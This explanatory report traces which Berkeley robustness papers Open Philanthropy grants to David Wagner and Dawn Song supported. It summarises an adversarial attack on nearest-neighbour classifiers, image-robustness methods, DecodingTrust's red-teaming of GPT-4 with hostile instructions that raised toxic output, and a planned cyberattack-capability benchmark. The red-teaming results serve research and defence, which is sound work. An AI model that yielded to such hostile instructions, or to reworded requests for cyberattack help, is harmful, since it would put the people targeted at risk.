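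| Paper | Other support named |
|---|---|
| Sitawarin and colleagues, random transformations | Hewlett Foundation, Berkeley DeepDrive, National Science Foundation, Google Cloud |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, part-based models | Hewlett Foundation, Berkeley DeepDrive, Google Cloud, Hofvarpnir Studios (computing) |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, PubDef | National Science Foundation, a joint Saudi–Berkeley security centre, Department of Homeland Security, IBM, Noyce Foundation, Google, Center for AI Safety (computing) |
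| *StruQ* | National Science Foundation, OpenAI, C3.ai's research institute, the joint Saudi–Berkeley centre, Department of Homeland Security, IBM, Google, Center for AI Safety (computing) |

The first two papers credit "generous gifts" from Open Philanthropy and Google Cloud, but give an award number only for Google's. Wagner's 2021 grant is still the most likely source for the random-transformation paper, since he wrote it with two members of his group while the grant was running. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), a later paper in the same line of work, named no funder in its acknowledgements as of July 2025, by which time the grant should have ended.

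Sitawarin, who later joined Google DeepMind, is the person most closely connected to the papers that acknowledge the grant. Yizheng Chen worked on the part-based models as a postdoctoral researcher and later became a professor at the University of Maryland. The other Berkeley co-authors besides Wagner were Zachary Golan-Strieb, Kornrapat Pongmala, Jaewon Chang, David Huang, Sizhe Chen and Julien Piet. None of the four papers states whose salary the grant paid.

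## What can be linked to the grant to Dawn Song?

One paper, *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, names Open Philanthropy as a supporter of Song herself. Chawin Sitawarin, Evgenios Kornaropoulos, Song and Wagner presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. According to its acknowledgements, the "second and third authors", Kornaropoulos and Song, "were supported by" three other funders "and Open Philanthropy".

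That wording names the funder but not the grant. Song's 2021 grant is the most likely source, since it was for this subject and was running when the paper came out. However, the four researchers posted the first version on 19 November 2020, about three months before the grant, and last revised it on 1 November 2021. The grant can't have paid for the original work, though it may have paid for some of the revision.

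The paper is also at least as much a product of Wagner's group. Sitawarin was Wagner's student, and his own funding acknowledgment credits "generous gifts" from Open Philanthropy, as do two of his later papers. The group also lists the code among its projects. Kornaropoulos shares a funding acknowledgment with Song, which suggests that he worked with her, but the paper lists his affiliation as George Mason University and does not state what post, if any, he held at Berkeley.

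Even this acknowledgement may not list every funder. The National Science Foundation's (NSF) record of the paper lists award 1909235, while the acknowledgement lists a different NSF award.

### Finding the nearest mistake

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and classifies a new point by a majority vote of the k closest ones. Engineers use it for recommendation and anomaly detection because it is simple and easy to interpret.

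The usual attack on images follows a gradient, but a vote has no useful gradient, because it stays the same until one neighbour replaces another and then it may flip. In 2020 Sitawarin and Wagner had got around this by replacing the vote with a smooth approximation. The 2021 paper used geometry instead. It also measured robustness differently from most work on images. Rather than fix a limit ε and count the mistakes, the researchers looked for the smallest change that causes one:

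minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the classifier getting x + δ wrong

Here ‖δ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original point and the altered one.

All the points that share the same k nearest examples form a region called an order-k Voronoi cell. Every point in a cell gets the same label, so the task is to find the nearest cell with the wrong label. Checking every cell is impractical, because with 10,000 stored examples and k = 3 there are about 167 billion possible sets of three. Two other groups had written attacks that used rules of thumb to choose which cells to check, so they could miss the nearest cell with the wrong label.

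The new algorithm, GeoAdEx, searches outwards from the test point:

1. Find the cell that contains the point and measure the distance from the point to each of the cell's walls.
2. Cross the nearest wall that leads to an unvisited cell.
3. If the new cell has the wrong label, stop.
4. Otherwise, measure the distance to the new cell's walls, add them to the list and go back to step 2.

The algorithm crosses walls in order of distance, so the first wrong cell it enters is the nearest. If it runs out of time before finding one, it still guarantees that no adversarial example is closer than the last wall it crossed, which most attacks can't do.

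The exact version is too slow for large datasets when k is more than 1, because each cell can have up to k(n − k) walls, where n is the number of stored examples. With 10,000 examples and k = 3, that is 29,991 walls. The researchers proved that crossing a wall replaces one of the k examples that define the current cell with a direct neighbour of at least one of those k. They therefore considered only the m closest examples to each of the k, which leaves at most k²m walls, or 180 if k = 3 and m = 20. The closest examples are not always the direct neighbours, so this shortcut can miss a wall, and the guarantee no longer holds.

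The researchers compared GeoAdEx with three earlier attacks on seven datasets, using 100 test points and repeating each experiment ten times. The table gives the average distance to the adversarial example each attack found for k = 3, where a smaller distance means a better attack.

| Dataset | Best earlier attack | GeoAdEx | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.424 | 0.365 | 14% |
| Covtype | 0.193 | 0.145 | 25% |
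| Diabetes | 0.106 | 0.079 | 25% |
| Fourclass | 0.108 | 0.107 | 1% |
| Gaussian | 0.044 | 0.043 | 4% |
| Letters | 0.113 | 0.109 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (two classes) | 0.155 | 0.151 | 3% |

Only the first three gains are clear, because the 95% confidence intervals of the two attacks overlap on the other four datasets. The average reduction shrank as k grew, from 11% at k = 3 to 4% at k = 7. At k = 7, Sitawarin and Wagner's older attack was slightly better on three datasets.

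GeoAdEx did best where the classes overlap, because a point in such data is surrounded by many small cells with different labels, and a less systematic search can easily miss one. But it was slow, sometimes taking about ten times as long as the second-best attack. When the attacks had only about a second per test point, at least one older attack was faster and better on two of the three datasets where the researchers compared running times. Extra time improved GeoAdEx's results but hardly changed those of the older attacks.

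On Covtype, the best earlier attack had overstated the average distance to a mistake by about a third. Correcting this is a real contribution, and Wagner had found the same kind of error in tests of image defences. The link to AI safety is weaker. Some researchers had combined nearest-neighbour classifiers with neural networks to make the networks more robust, but the classifiers have little in common with the advanced systems that worried Open Philanthropy.

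### Other robustness papers from Song's group

Song co-wrote several other papers on robustness at around this time, and it would be easy to credit the grant with them.

One of them, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), was first posted in June 2020, too early to be linked to the grant. Its results still bear on Daniel Dewey's hope that robustness research would help models generalise. The researchers tested image classifiers on changes that occur without any attacker. They collected 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects that classifiers normally see in photographs. A standard network got 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions wrong. Adversarial training raised these error rates to 25.1% and 68.6%. At least by this test, learning to resist small pixel changes had not given the model a better concept of the objects.

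Altering the training images in varied ways worked better and reduced the error rate on renditions to 53.2%. The same approach hardly helped when classifiers trained on North American shopfronts had to classify French ones. They made about twice as many mistakes on the French shopfronts, whichever method the researchers used.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) appeared in December 2021, while the grant was running. Its joint first authors, Dan Hendrycks and Andy Zou, were both at Berkeley. They wanted one training method that would improve several kinds of reliability together, since adversarial training improves one and damages others.

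PixMix blends each training image with structurally complex pictures. The researchers gathered 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images that strongly activate particular parts of a neural network. For each training image, the program picks a random number of mixing rounds, up to four. In each round, it combines the image with one of these pictures or an altered copy of the original, using addition or multiplication. The label stays the same, so the network has to recognise a bird, for example, despite the added patterns.

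| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | PixMix |
|---|---|---|
| Error on images with blur, fog, noise and similar damage | 26.4% | 9.5% |
| Error under attack (2/255) | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy | 22.7% | 3.7% |
| Score for spotting unfamiliar images (50 is chance, 100 perfect) | 91.9 | 97.0 |

PixMix made a large difference on every test except the one for adversarial attacks. In that test, the attacker could change each pixel value by only 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, and still fooled the model more than four times out of five. On the larger ImageNet collection, an attacker with the same limit reduced every method's accuracy to zero. The paper is good evidence that Song's collaborators were working on reliability in a broad sense, but it made little progress on adversarial robustness.

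*PixMix*'s link to the grant is unproven. Neither *PixMix* nor *The Many Faces of Robustness* has acknowledgements between the conclusion and the references. Jacob Steinhardt also co-wrote both papers, and his separate Open Philanthropy grant covered robustness too. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates his three-year grant to December 2019, so it covered the whole period in which the group wrote *PixMix*. If Open Philanthropy's money did support *PixMix*, Steinhardt's grant is at least as likely a source as Song's.

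*Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which Song co-authored, is closer to the stated subject of her grant. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few, and a single model trained against both usually resists each less well than a model trained against that one alone. The researchers built PROTECTOR, which first guesses which type of change an attacker has made and then passes the image to a classifier trained against that type. They argued that an attacker would struggle to fool both stages, because changes that disguise the type of attack tend to be less effective against the second classifier. PROTECTOR beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by more than 5% on two standard image datasets. The grant was meant to support this sort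 of work, but no documented link connects it to the paper.

### Song's move to language models

In 2023 Song, like Wagner, turned to language models. She co-wrote *DecodingTrust*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, robustness and four other topics. *DecodingTrust* ran many of the tests both under normal conditions and with instructions written to make the model misbehave.

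In one test, the researchers gave the models 1,200 prompts likely to draw out offensive text and generated 25 continuations of each. GPT-4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 31% of the prompts when given harmless background instructions, and for all of them when given hostile ones. Hostile instructions also increased how often GPT-4 agreed with stereotypes by more than they did for GPT-3.5. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 was easier to misuse because it followed instructions more precisely. If they were right, making a model better at following instructions, which users want, can also make it less robust.

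Song described this work in a conference talk in December 2023, about two months before her grant was due to end. In the talk, *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, Song (2023) said that researchers had made "tremendous" progress on attacks but that progress on defences had been extremely slow: "we really don't have effective general adversarial defenses today". She was speaking about the whole field, including her own group's work.

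As a partial answer, she pointed to a project led by Hendrycks and published that year as *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers looked for directions in a language model's internal activations that correspond to properties such as honesty. A researcher can read the activations along such a direction to check whether the model is being honest, or shift them along it to change how the model behaves. Unlike the earlier defences, this method works on the model's activations instead of on the input.

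Song was one of 21 authors of that paper, most of them outside Berkeley. Another was Zico Kolter, who had his own robustness grant from Open Philanthropy. With so many authors, a general acknowledgement of Open Philanthropy would be weak evidence that Song's grant supported the paper.

### The 2025 cyberattack benchmark

Open Philanthropy's $3,390,000 award to Song's group in June 2025 has a much clearer purpose. It supports a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for measuring how well language models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Good Ventures, the project will cover "the full cyber-attack kill chain", which means the stages of an attack from studying a target to achieving the attacker's goal.

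Testing the stages together matters because a model that does well on each stage separately can still fail at the whole attack. A model that completed each of five independent stages 80% of the time would complete all five only about 33% of the time. A benchmark that tested a single skill could make such a model look more dangerous than it was. It could also understate the danger of a model that was mediocre at most stages but good at recovering from its own errors.

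The subject is nearly the reverse of the 2021 grant's, because the benchmark tests the model as an attacker, while robustness research treats it as the target. A high score on the benchmark is therefore a sign of danger to anyone whose computers the model might be used against, whereas a high score in robustness research is desirable. The benchmark will not make any model harder to fool. Its value depends on whether developers and governments act on the results, for example by adding safeguards before a release.

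Both kinds of test can be falsely reassuring. A weak attack makes a defence look strong, and a poor set of tools or instructions can make a capable model look harmless. Song's experience with attacks is therefore relevant to the new project. Robustness also affects how much a dangerous capability matters. Training a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks protects people only if users can't get it to help by rewording their requests or arguing with it.

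Both awards were for three years, but the later one provides roughly $1.1 million a year, about ten times as much as the 2021 grant. It came from a request for proposals on better tests of what language models can do, and it has a stated product. The 2021 grant, as Open Philanthropy described it, supported "research by Professor Dawn Song" on a broad subject and did not commit her to a specific product.

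Open Philanthropy also recommended $2,937,000 for another benchmark, led by Percy Liang at Stanford, which measures the cybersecurity skills of language-model agents. Song's three-year award runs until about June 2028.
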